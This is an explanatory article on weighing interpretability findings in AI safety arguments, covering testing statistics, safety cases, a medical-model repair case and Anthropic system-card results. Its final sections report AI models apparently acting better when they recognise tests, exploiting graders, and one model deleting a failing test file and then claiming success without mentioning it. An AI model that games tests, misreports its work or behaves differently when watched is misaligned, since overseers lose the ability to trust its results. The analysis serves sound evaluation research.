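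A single failure raises the limit considerably. If one of ten templates fails, up to 39% of all templates may fail, and the company would need 93 templates with only one failure to bring the limit back to 5%. The engineers have to set the number of templates in advance and count every result, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they declare a failing template out of scope and report that all the others passed.

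The number of prompts per template still matters because the engineers have to judge each template correctly. Their draft claim requires the ablation to prevent at least half of the switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose it prevents only 40% under one template. If the engineers test that template on 20 questions where the unmodified tutor switches to a wrong answer, it will pass by luck about 24% of the time, compared with about 3% for 100 such questions.

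A good template can also fail by chance. If the ablation really prevents 60% of switches under all 59 templates, testing each template with 20 questions would wrongly fail seven or eight of them, while testing each with 100 questions would wrongly fail about one. Requiring every template to pass is therefore practical only if the effect is comfortably above the pass mark or the company can run many questions per template.

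### Random samples, hand-written templates and hostile users

All these limits assume that the engineers draw their templates at random from those in use, in proportion to how often each occurs, rather than write their own. "5% of templates" therefore means the templates behind 5% of pupils' messages.

Suppose that 30% of pupils' challenges only express doubt, as in "Are you sure?", and that the ablation fails on all of them. A random sample of ten challenges would include at least one of these 97% of the time. But if engineers wrote ten templates with "I believe the answer is (B)" in mind, the templates might include none, and adding 49 more in the same style would not help. The formula would then give a limit of 5% when the real failure rate was 30%.

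Hand-written templates also resemble one another because the same few people write them. They share vocabulary and spelling, and they use complete sentences. Templates written by a language model may be too similar as well, since its rewordings may keep the original's structure. Such sets are still useful for finding failures, but even many passes do not justify claiming that the mechanism holds for a given percentage of prompts.

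The company could get closer to a random sample by running a supervised trial, collecting the messages in which pupils challenge an answer, and drawing some at random. It should draw from several schools and take no more than one message from each pupil, since one pupil's messages tend to be alike. It can then keep each message's wording and vary the science question. The sample would represent only the pupils in the trial at that time, so a new age group or country would require a new sample.

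Random sampling offers little protection against a user who is looking for a failure. If 1% of templates fail, an ordinary pupil will rarely use one. But someone who tries 299 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure, by the same calculation the company used to decide to test 299. A determined user would do better by adjusting wordings that almost cause a failure. Pupils also talk to each other, so a wording that makes the tutor agree could go from one message in a thousand to one in ten within a week. To test for hostile use, the company needs people who search for failures, and it should not use their results to estimate the failure rate for ordinary pupils.

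### Why a claim near its threshold is expensive

The number of trials also depends on how close the true value is to the pass mark. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum amount of testing needed to settle a claim about a mechanism. It defines a certificate as a rule that decides after each trial whether to stop and assert the claim, and that asserts a false claim with probability at most α.

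Many possible mechanisms would make a given claim false. Some would produce results so unlike the real ones that a few trials could rule them out. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results would look most like those of the real mechanism. The information distance, D\*, is the average evidence that one trial provides against this nearest falsifying mechanism, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way. A certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

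log(1/α) / D\*

trials. At the usual α of 0.05, the numerator is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If D\* is zero, the experiment cannot reliably establish the claim, however many trials it includes.

He and colleagues applied this to claims about attention heads. In each trial, they patched a few heads at the last token with outputs from a prompt that called for a different answer. The trial succeeded if the model then preferred that other answer. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. For such a claim, D\* depends on the true success rate of the best set, μ, and the threshold, τ:

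D\* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of 90%, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| True success rate | D\* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0513 | 58 |
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 |
| 92% | 0.00237 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.000573 | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.000141 | about 21,200 |

When a success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart. A set of heads that works on 91% of prompts would be expected to succeed 910 times in 1,000 trials, and one that works on exactly 90% would be expected to succeed 900 times. Chance alone often moves either count by 10 or more, so 1,000 trials can't reliably distinguish the two sets, even though only the first works on more than 90% of prompts.

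Researchers commonly measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the rate exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on GPT-2 small and five similar models, using false claims whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. These claims passed 38% of the time with batches of 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. At a success rate near 90%, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, six times the half-point gap. In 3,600 audits of these models, the certificates contained none of the false claims.

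Reusing the prompts from the search that found the heads increases the share of false claims accepted. In a larger set of 855 false claims, some of them false by a wide margin, claims tested on batches of 100 fresh prompts were accepted 12% of the time. Based on estimates from the 256 prompts used in the search, 151 claims (18%) would have been accepted, because the search favours heads that happened to do well on those prompts.

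He and colleagues then tried the method on seven instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each claim, they used a pilot study to predict how many trials they would need, and registered the claim and the prediction before the first trial. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 trials each. The number of trials fell within the predicted 80% interval for 89% of the certified claims. A company could therefore use a pilot to find out whether it can run enough trials to settle a claim, and choose a lower threshold before the real test if it can't. With a true success rate of 92%, lowering the threshold from 90% to 84% would cut the minimum number of trials from about 1,260 to 106.

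The three claims that could not be certified all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best sets succeeded in 98.04% to 98.10% of trials. If the true rate were 98.04%, certification would take more than 700,000 trials on average, but the budget was 200,000.

Showing that no single head in a model was enough at the 90% threshold took between 672 and 2,560 trials, but showing that no pair was enough took between about 110,000 and 330,000. It therefore takes far more trials to establish that a mechanism consists of *exactly* three heads, which requires ruling out every pair, than to establish that three heads are enough.

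### The population behind a certificate

Each certificate covers only the set of prompts from which its trials were drawn. For the indirect-object task, He and colleagues wrote 12 templates and filled them with names, places and objects. They used six templates for the capitals of countries and a single format for multiple-choice questions. The thousands of trials were independent draws from these sets, so the certificates are sound for the stated claims, but running more trials would not extend them to new templates.

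The success rates are also averages over templates. If the 12 templates are equally common and a set of heads works every time on 11 of them and never on the last, its success rate is 11/12, or 91.7%. A certificate that the set succeeds on more than 90% of prompts could then be correct even though the mechanism fails on every prompt from one template.

The result for refusal has similar limits. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once a certain direction is removed. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the 572 requests in the test population. He and colleagues used each model's standard chat layout and counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 phrases. The certificate doesn't cover reworded requests, other system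 prompts, or refusals that begin differently.

Each certificate also applies only to the weights tested. Across ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed, the smallest set of heads found to carry the answer to the indirect object task ranged from one to five heads, while accuracy stayed between 91% and 99%. The largest of the seven instruction-tuned models was tested with weights compressed to four bits, so its certificates apply only to that version.

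Their theory explains why no certificate can extend to templates outside the sample. A second model could have heads that behave identically to the first model's on the 12 templates but fail on all others. Every trial on the 12 templates would then have the same distribution of results in both models. The second model is therefore a falsifying mechanism, at an information distance of zero, for the broader claim that the heads work on other templates, so the experiment cannot certify that claim at any sample size.

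The company can avoid this by drawing a new template at random for each trial. It can count one template, tested on 100 questions, as a single trial that passes or fails, and try to certify that more than 95% of templates pass. If every template passes, D\* is log(1/0.95), and the minimum is log 20 / log(1/0.95) = 58.4 trials, which rounds up to the 59 templates calculated earlier. The minimum average rises to about 250 templates if 98% pass, and to more than 600 if 97% pass.

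## Turning the test results into limits on where the model may be used

Suppose the tutoring company draws 59 templates at random from messages in which pupils name a wrong answer, and ablating its three heads passes the test under every one. The engineers can then say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of such templates fail. To decide whether to release the tutor, the company also has to work out how much of its argument for release depends on those heads, and who would be harmed if the finding were wrong.

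### Safety cases and the context of use

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already do this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so missing evidence counts against release.

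Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to describe the system and its intended setting in detail, and to list which later changes would require a new safety case. The scope should also state any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, or a forbidden use such as medical diagnosis. The developer may have to explain how it will prevent the forbidden uses.

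Critics object that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A circuit diagram could add to the false assurance, because few of the people who approve a release can tell how narrow the experiment behind the diagram was.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also ties evidence to a particular use. Its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company has to establish a model's credibility for a context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. How much evidence the company needs depends on two separate ratings: model influence (how heavily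 the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do).

The draft illustrates this with two imaginary drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. For Drug B, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. The consequence of an error is also high, but the manufacturer measures a sample of vials from every batch as well, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

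Reviewers can apply these ratings to a mechanistic claim, even though FDA did not write them for interpretability findings. They would ask how much of the release decision depends on the claim and what harm would follow if it were false. In the Drug B example, the manufacturer reduces the risk by adding an independent check, without learning anything more about the model.

### Six steps from a use to a decision

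1. Name the use and the harm, and set a limit on how often the harm may occur.
2. Find the step of the safety argument that relies on the mechanism.
3. Write the scope statement, which sets out the conditions under which the mechanistic claim has been shown to hold.
4. Compare those conditions with the inputs that users will send.
5. Assume that the claim is false, and work out what would happen and who would notice.
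6. Allow, restrict or refuse the use.

For the tutor, the harm is that a pupil leaves with a false belief the model could have corrected. Suppose the company sets its limit at 10%, so that the tutor may abandon a right answer in no more than one in ten of the conversations in which a pupil challenges it. (The numbers for the tutor in this section are all invented.)

The company might argue that the tutor answers science questions correctly when asked plainly, that it keeps to a right answer under pressure, and that the teacher's review catches some of the remaining errors. Only the claim about pressure involves the three heads. Removing the finding about the heads would not weaken that claim for the wordings the engineers tested, because they measured how often the modified tutor switches answers, and that rate would be the same even if they had misunderstood what the heads do. The company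 needs the finding only if it assumes that the tutor will respond to untested wordings as it did to the tested ones because the same heads are responsible.

One doubtful step can greatly weaken an argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks whose seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If six components were that certain but the seventh was a mechanistic claim at 80%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 77%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on such judgements, but even a rough version shows which doubt matters most.

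The engineers already have a draft of their claim about the heads, with its model version, layers, templates and pass marks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, followed a similar rule for other people's results. They recorded each mechanistic finding with the model checkpoints and type of intervention tested, and where such details were missing they kept only a narrower claim. For a release, the scope statement also needs a part about the product:

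> This statement covers pupils aged 14 to 18 who ask science questions in English through the school app and challenge an answer by naming another option in a single message. It does not cover challenges that name no option, challenges late in a long conversation, or other subjects. It expires after 12 months, or earlier if the weights, the hidden instructions or the answer format change.

The company then compares this with the challenges it saw in a supervised trial.

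| Kind of challenge | Share of challenges | Covered by the statement | Tutor abandons a right answer | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer in a single message | 55% | Yes | 8% | 4.4 points |
| Only expresses doubt | 30% | No | 31% | 9.3 points |
| Names a wrong answer late in a long conversation | 15% | No | 9% | 1.4 points |

The tutor would give way in about 15% of challenges, which is over the limit, and expressions of doubt account for most of that 15%. If the company had no measurements for the two kinds of challenge its statement doesn't cover, it could not rule out that the tutor gave way to them every time, and the overall rate could be as high as 49%.

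Average accuracy cannot replace this comparison because it can hide changes on individual questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and checked that the meaning had not changed. Accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case more than 23% of questions were marked differently after rewording. On one set of school mathematics problems, the researchers took GPT-3.5's most common result across the wordings of each question. That result differed from the one for the original wording on 12.7% of the questions, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

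The fifth step is to work out what would happen if the three heads were not responsible under some of the wordings the statement covers. Suppose the unmodified tutor gives way 40% of the time when a pupil names a wrong answer. If the ablation did nothing under 5% of templates, the highest share consistent with the 59 passes, the ablated tutor's rate would rise from 8% to 9.6%, still within the limit. If it did nothing under half of them, the rate would be 24%. The teacher would probably notice that within a few weeks, but some pupils would have learned wrong answers by then. A clinic whose patients ask about combining medicines might not notice until someone was hurt.

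The company should therefore not release the tutor in its present form if pupils can type their challenges. If pupils could challenge an answer only by choosing another option in a single message, the expected rate would be 8%, and a release would be defensible.

### What each result permits

| Results of the tests | What the finding may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across all tests | Carry a step of the safety argument | Only within the scope statement, with checks after release |
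| Stable within one template family | Carry the step if the product admits only that family; otherwise, support other evidence | The company controls the wording and can show that users can't get round it |
| Readable but not causal | Serve as a measured detector | The company reports misses and false alarms for each kind of input and makes no claim about the cause |
| Stable location with variable effect | Support other evidence | The company relies on the smallest effect measured on relevant inputs |
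| Unstable throughout | Suggest further tests | The finding stays out of the safety argument |

Even a finding that passes every test may be too weak for a dangerous use. The 59 successful templates are still consistent with failure on one wording in twenty, which might be acceptable for tutoring but shouldn't be in a clinic. When the possible harm is severe, the finding should be one of several independent reasons to think the system is safe.

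Probes can detect a signal associated with hallucinations in medical models, but that signal does not cause them. A hospital could still use such a probe to send doubtful answers to a doctor. The case for using it would depend on how many wrong answers the probe misses, and the hospital would have no grounds to claim it had found or removed the source of the errors.

The prompt-injection experiments showed that a stable location isn't enough. In Qwen3-4B, the correction worked on only about 12% of the more varied prompts, so a developer who needs to stop half of all attacks can't rely on it. Variation in a correction's effect would matter much less if even the smallest effect on relevant inputs were large enough for the intended use.

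A finding may be stable across prompts but not across languages, and which result matters then depends on the product. A company that serves only English speakers can disregard a failure in Portuguese, as long as it can block Portuguese messages. A finding too narrow to justify a release can still justify refusing one, because testing a single prompt template can show that a harmful mechanism exists.

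### When the scope is too narrow

FDA lists five ways a company can respond when a model is not credible enough. The company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. A company with a narrow mechanistic finding has much the same options.

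The easiest limit to apply is often a fixed template in the product. Pupils could choose an option from a menu, and the app would write the message in a tested form. The app could also have an "Are you sure?" button that sends the original question to the model again in a new conversation, so the model never receives the expression of doubt. The company would then no longer need to know which attention heads respond to doubt.

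Restricting the users or tasks also keeps the product's use closer to what was tested. The company could offer the tutor only for practice questions with a known answer, and leave out history and long conversations. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of a general release, because nobody can assess every risk of a system that people use for anything they like. They add that a wider scope, where developers can justify one, benefits both developers and society. Each restriction therefore gives up some of that benefit, and the company should lift it once evidence supports the wider use.

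Human review is easy to overrate. Suppose the teacher reads one conversation in ten and recognizes four out of five abandoned answers. The review then catches 8% of them, usually after the pupil has gone home. This works well for detecting a rise in the tutor's error rate, but it protects very few pupils. To protect all of them, someone would have to check every answer before the pupil sees it. When a person is part of the process, the FDA wants developers to test the person and the model together, because a reviewer who trusts the model may stop looking closely.

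More evidence helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the mechanistic finding. In the seven-component argument, confidence in the mechanistic claim was 80%, which reduced confidence in the conclusion to 77%. Suppose behavioural tests give a separate reason for the same step, with 90% confidence. If the two reasons are independent and either would be enough, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 98%, and confidence in the conclusion rises to about 94%. Barrett and colleagues mention diverse arguments of this kind as a possible improvement. But if the engineers used the same templates for the mechanistic and behavioural tests, a wording missing from one would be missing from the other, and the gain would be smaller.

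When none of this is enough, the company should refuse the use. It can do so without proof that the tutor is unsafe, because a safety case assumes the tutor is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

### What a fixed template leaves uncontrolled

A template fixes only the words around its slots. If one slot accepts free text, a pupil can type "B, but my teacher says you're always wrong about this", and the message is no longer in the tested form. Even when a slot is filled from a menu, the choice can matter, as the position of the object did in the questions about boxes.

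The model also receives earlier messages in the conversation and, if the tutor has web search, pages that the company did not write. The company may add a line to the hidden instructions to make the tutor friendlier, or its supplier may update the model without changing its name. The app would look the same to pupils after either change, but the test results would no longer apply to it.

Some problems will come from the menu instead of the model. A pupil who thinks the right answer lies somewhere between B and C has to choose one of them, so the tutor will reply to an opinion the pupil doesn't hold. Frustrated pupils may copy the question into a general chatbot, where none of the company's evidence applies. The company should therefore count how often pupils abandon the menu, as well as how often the tutor gives way.

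A template also doesn't make answers correct. If the model gets a question wrong, fixed wording may only make it give the same wrong answer every time.

### A worked case: reworded questions about chest X-rays

MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about images, sometimes changes its answer about a chest X-ray when someone rewords the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause and tried to fix it. They scored each answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". When two wordings give margins with opposite signs, the answer has flipped.

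To study the cause, they collected 158 pairs of questions on which the model had flipped. In each pair, both answers were clear and a language model trained on clinical text rated the questions as nearly identical in meaning. Because they selected the pairs for flipping, the collection can't show how common the fault is. In the benchmark that supplied their other questions, only 0.16% of pairs flipped. (The repair was tested on a separate set that also happens to contain 158 questions.)

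The researchers examined the model's state at layer 17 with a sparse autoencoder and picked out Feature 3818. Their main example is a pair of differently worded questions about fluid around the lungs. In the patch, they removed the change in Feature 3818 from the model's state while the model processed the second wording.

| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" | Second wording, after the patch |
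|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3818 | 0 | 268 | – |
| Margin | 8.75 | −0.625 | 2.0 |
| Answer | Yes | No | Yes |

The patch recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points between the two margins, or 28%, and restored the original answer. Patching ten other features recovered 8% on average. This is causal evidence, but the paper reports it for only one of the 158 pairs. The comparison was also easy to beat, because the ten features had barely changed between the two wordings, so patching them would be expected to do little. A random change of the same size as the one in Feature 3818 would have been a harder test.

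The feature's role is also unclear. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from those about ruling it out. On one X-ray, its average activation was 344.5 for four questions of the first kind and exactly 0 for four of the second. But both questions in the main example are about whether fluid is present, and the feature was 0 for one and 268 for the other. In a separate check on 30 pairs where the answer did not flip, the feature changed by more than 10 units in three, including one change of 185, so a large change in the feature is not enough to flip an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe their work as a case study and not a complete account of the fault.

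For the repair, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They put these adapters in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and trained them on 500 pairs of questions. Training for consistency alone had failed, because the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. Its answers never depended on the wording, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They therefore trained the model to minimize

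½[KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] − log p(y) − log p′(y)

where p and p′ are the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" under the two wordings, and y is the correct answer. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. A model that always says "Yes" does perfectly on the part in brackets, but the last two terms penalize it heavily whenever the right answer is "No".

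| Test questions | Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training questions | Answers that flip | 14.6% (23) | 4.4% (7) |
| | Average difference in margin | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| | Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| 250 from PadChest, a Spanish collection | Answers that flip | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| | Average difference in margin | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| | Accuracy | 66.4% | 69.4% |

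The repair clearly helped on the MIMIC-CXR questions, and part of the improvement carried over to another country's images. With seven flips in 158 questions, the true flip rate could be from about 2% to 9%. The small loss of accuracy may be due to chance, though a test of this size could easily miss a real drop of several points. The PadChest figures need an explanation, since 7.8% of 250 questions is 19.5, so the published rate can't be a simple count.

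The repair's success is not evidence that Feature 3818 caused the fault. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put adapters in other layers and tested them on 355 validation questions, the flips disappeared whichever layers they used. Adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. The researchers suggest that an early change may prevent the sensitivity from developing. Alternatively, training on matched pairs may work almost anywhere in the network, in which case they could have made the repair without looking for a mechanism.

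Now suppose a hospital wants clinicians to type their own yes-or-no questions about an X-ray and act on the repaired model's answers before a radiologist has seen the image. The harm it fears is that a clinician sends home a patient with a collapsed lung. The supplier argues that the repair removed the cause of the inconsistent answers and will therefore work for new wordings. This step relies on the mechanism, and the evidence supports only a very narrow scope statement:

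> In the original MedGemma-4B, for one chest X-ray and one pair of questions, removing the change in Feature 3818 at layer 17 restored 28% of the difference in margin and reversed the flip. The test used one fixed instruction that asked for only "Yes" or "No". This result does not cover other pairs, findings, layers or instructions, or the model with adapters.

The finding does not cover the repaired model, which is the one the hospital would use. Nobody has run most of the stability tests on the finding, and until someone does, it belongs in the last row of the table and may only suggest further tests. The evidence for the repair is much better, but it is behavioural and comes from two collections of yes-or-no questions. The model's influence on the clinician and the consequence of an error would both be high, so this use has the same high risk rating as Drug A.

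The January 2025 draft concerns drugs, and the hospital would find little settled guidance on devices like this one. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. A month earlier, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The discussion paper, as quoted by DHInsights, warns that tests designed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit these devices. A fixed list of questions would bound part of the input, but the images would still vary from patient to patient.

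With these facts, the hospital could reasonably decide as follows. The decision is an illustration, not medical or regulatory advice.

The repaired model may not answer clinicians' own questions before a radiologist has read the image. It may be used in a trial in which software asks it a fixed list of yes-or-no questions after the radiologist has reported. Nobody sees the answers while treating the patient. The hospital compares them with the radiologist's report and records errors separately for each finding and each type of X-ray machine. The safety argument does not rely on Feature 3818. Any change to the adapters, the instruction or the list of questions requires a new decision.

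The fixed list would stop answers from flipping between wordings, but many wrong answers would remain. The repaired model was wrong on 28 of the 158 MIMIC-CXR questions and about 31% of the PadChest questions.

The hospital should first measure the repaired model's errors on its own X-rays. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts about a safety case by how much each would weaken the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. Patching the other 157 pairs would be quick and would show whether Feature 3818 matters beyond one example. But even a perfect result would leave the refusal in place, because it would not make the model's answers more accurate.

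## Judging the interpretability evidence in developers' safety reports

The hospital can patch the other 157 pairs of questions itself, because Google publishes MedGemma's weights. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can't look inside the model and has to rely on what the developer reports. With each major Claude release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report often more than 200 pages long on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Since February 2026 the company has also published risk reports, which cover all its models and the safeguards around them. Both contain a few findings about model internals and many more behavioural results.

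A reader can judge such a finding in four steps:

1. Note which version of the model the researchers examined. It is often not the one on sale.
2. Find the conclusion that the finding supports, which may be in another chapter or another document.
3. List what the researchers varied (prompts, directions, layers, strength of the intervention) and what they held fixed.
4. Cross the finding out and reread the argument. If the conclusion stands on the remaining evidence, the finding carried little weight.

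Many of the internal findings in Anthropic's 2026 documents concern evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model treats its situation as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

To find a direction for evaluation awareness, Anthropic's researchers record the model's activations on prompts that describe a test and on matched prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

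v = mean activation (test prompts) − mean activation (matched prompts)

They then steer the model by subtracting a multiple of v from the residual stream at every layer while it works. The subtracted vector is one-tenth the average size of an activation in the middle layer. To see whether the model now behaves worse, they run automated audits, in which a second model plays the users and simulates the tools, and a grader scores the transcripts. For comparison, they also steer with directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

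Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 all describe this experiment.

| | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.8 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness directions tested | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Directions that clearly increased misaligned behaviour | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of irrelevant directions | Much smaller | Smaller or undetectable | Smaller, but also an increase |
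| Damage to the model's output | Negligible | Negligible | Measurable for every direction |
| Version tested | Released model | An early version | An earlier snapshot |

The Opus 4.6 result shows why a reader should ask what was varied. The one effective direction came from a pair of sentences in which the assistant was either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or just having a conversation. Two of the other directions came from a broader set of prompts about evaluation, and the fourth contrasted fiction with reality. All four were plausible ways to capture the idea of a test. If Anthropic had tried only the first, it would have concluded that suppressing evaluation awareness makes the model behave worse. If it had tried only one of the others, it would have seen little effect. Because it published all four, a reader can see that the finding depends on the wording used to build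 the direction.

The researchers reused the effective direction for Opus 4.8, where it still came from a single pair of sentences. One sentence differs from the other by both mentioning testing and calling the conversation simulated, so the direction may represent either idea or both.

The researchers changed the directions and some of the audit scenarios between models, and steering damaged the output in Opus 4.8, so the second row of the table does not show that awareness matters more in each new model. One irrelevant direction reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as the awareness directions did. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase in bad behaviour may therefore come from disrupting the model. Comparing scores under the awareness directions with scores under the irrelevant ones is more useful than comparing them with the unsteered model's score, and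 it gives a smaller effect.

Even if steering had not damaged the output, Opus 4.6's increased cooperation with harmful requests would have two possible explanations. Anthropic considers that the model might be more willing to assist with misuse in real deployment than the audits suggest. Alternatively, asking "Is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognizes a suspicious request, and it would do the same with a real criminal. Only the first explanation is a reason to distrust the audits, and the experiment can't show which is correct because steering removes the representation in both cases.

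In other tests of Opus 4.6, the model almost never resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, with or without steering. This is reassuring only if steering made the model stop treating the scenario as a test. Anthropic checked this for blackmail by translating the model's activations at 50 random tokens into English and looking for any mention of a test. With steering, signs that the model recognized the test became much less common but remained fairly frequent. The near-zero rate of blackmail therefore still comes largely from runs in which the model may have recognized the test.

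That check also has a weakness, because a single positive token counts the whole transcript. If the translation wrongly mentioned a test at 1% of tokens (an invented rate) and the errors were independent, the check would flag about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model was unaware of being tested. A reader would need the error rate per token to know how much awareness was left.

For Opus 4.8, the published details support a scope statement like this one:

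Subtracting any of three directions meant to represent evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour in an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. Each direction was subtracted at every layer, at one strength, in 200 simulated audit scenarios. Scenarios in which the model talks about being tested were somewhat overrepresented. Subtracting irrelevant directions had a smaller effect, and all the interventions also made the output worse. The result does not cover the released model, other strengths, sessions with real tools, or the rate of misaligned behaviour in ordinary use.

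### Reading the signs without changing them

Anthropic also tries to measure how often the model is aware of being evaluated. For Mythos Preview, it used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to turn an activation into a short English description. The researchers first removed audits that openly told the model about a test. They then applied the verbalizer at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, and a grader decided whether the description mentioned an evaluation.

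The results depend heavily on what is counted. The model showed awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in a majority of investigations, which can include several conversations. Anthropic suspects that some of this comes from debriefings late in an investigation, where the auditor talks more openly about testing. A summary that gave only the per-turn figure would be accurate but would make the problem seem small.

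As a control, the researchers examined 465 real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff and found latent awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests no matter what it reads. But the sessions also differed from the audits in content, since the staff were mostly writing software, while the audits included threats of shutdown and discoveries of crime. Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

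The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. The two instruments were meant to measure the same thing, yet they often flagged different turns. The card illustrates unspoken awareness with four conversations that both instruments flagged, including one in which a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts. These cases are convincing individually, but Anthropic chose them because both instruments flagged them, so they can't show how reliable either instrument is on other conversations.

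For Opus 4.8, the researchers compared probe scores from simulated coding audits with those from real sessions. Among audits modelled on real sessions, about 30% scored no higher than the median real session. If the probes couldn't distinguish the two groups, the figure would be about 50%. By this measure, these audits are fairly realistic but still recognizable. Audits outside the coding setting were much easier to distinguish from real sessions. Even if nobody knows what the probe directions represent, Anthropic can use this finding to identify which of its tests the model can most easily tell from real use.

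### Signs of a grader, a broken rule and a false answer

During training, a model earns rewards from a grader, and it may learn to please the grader instead of doing the task well. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in tens of thousands of Opus 4.8's training episodes, using a verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each. In about 5% of episodes, the activations suggested that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt did mention a grader, the model appeared to be exploiting the grader.

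Anthropic describes this result as preliminary and doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low because the researchers sampled few tokens, or too high because another model classified the descriptions. It is also an average over training, so it may not apply to the finished model. Anthropic concludes only that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this kind of thinking, a conclusion that would hold even if the rate were far off.

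Two interpretability methods gave conflicting results for an episode from Mythos Preview's training. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On roughly 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned worry about grading. A sparse autoencoder found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for graders.

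That may well be right, but it means the autoencoder could have supported the finding but not counted against it. The prompt also told the model that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so some thought of a grader is unsurprising. The researchers did not test whether that thought affected the model's behaviour. The deletion and the misleading report are behaviours, and they would be just as serious without the verbalizer.

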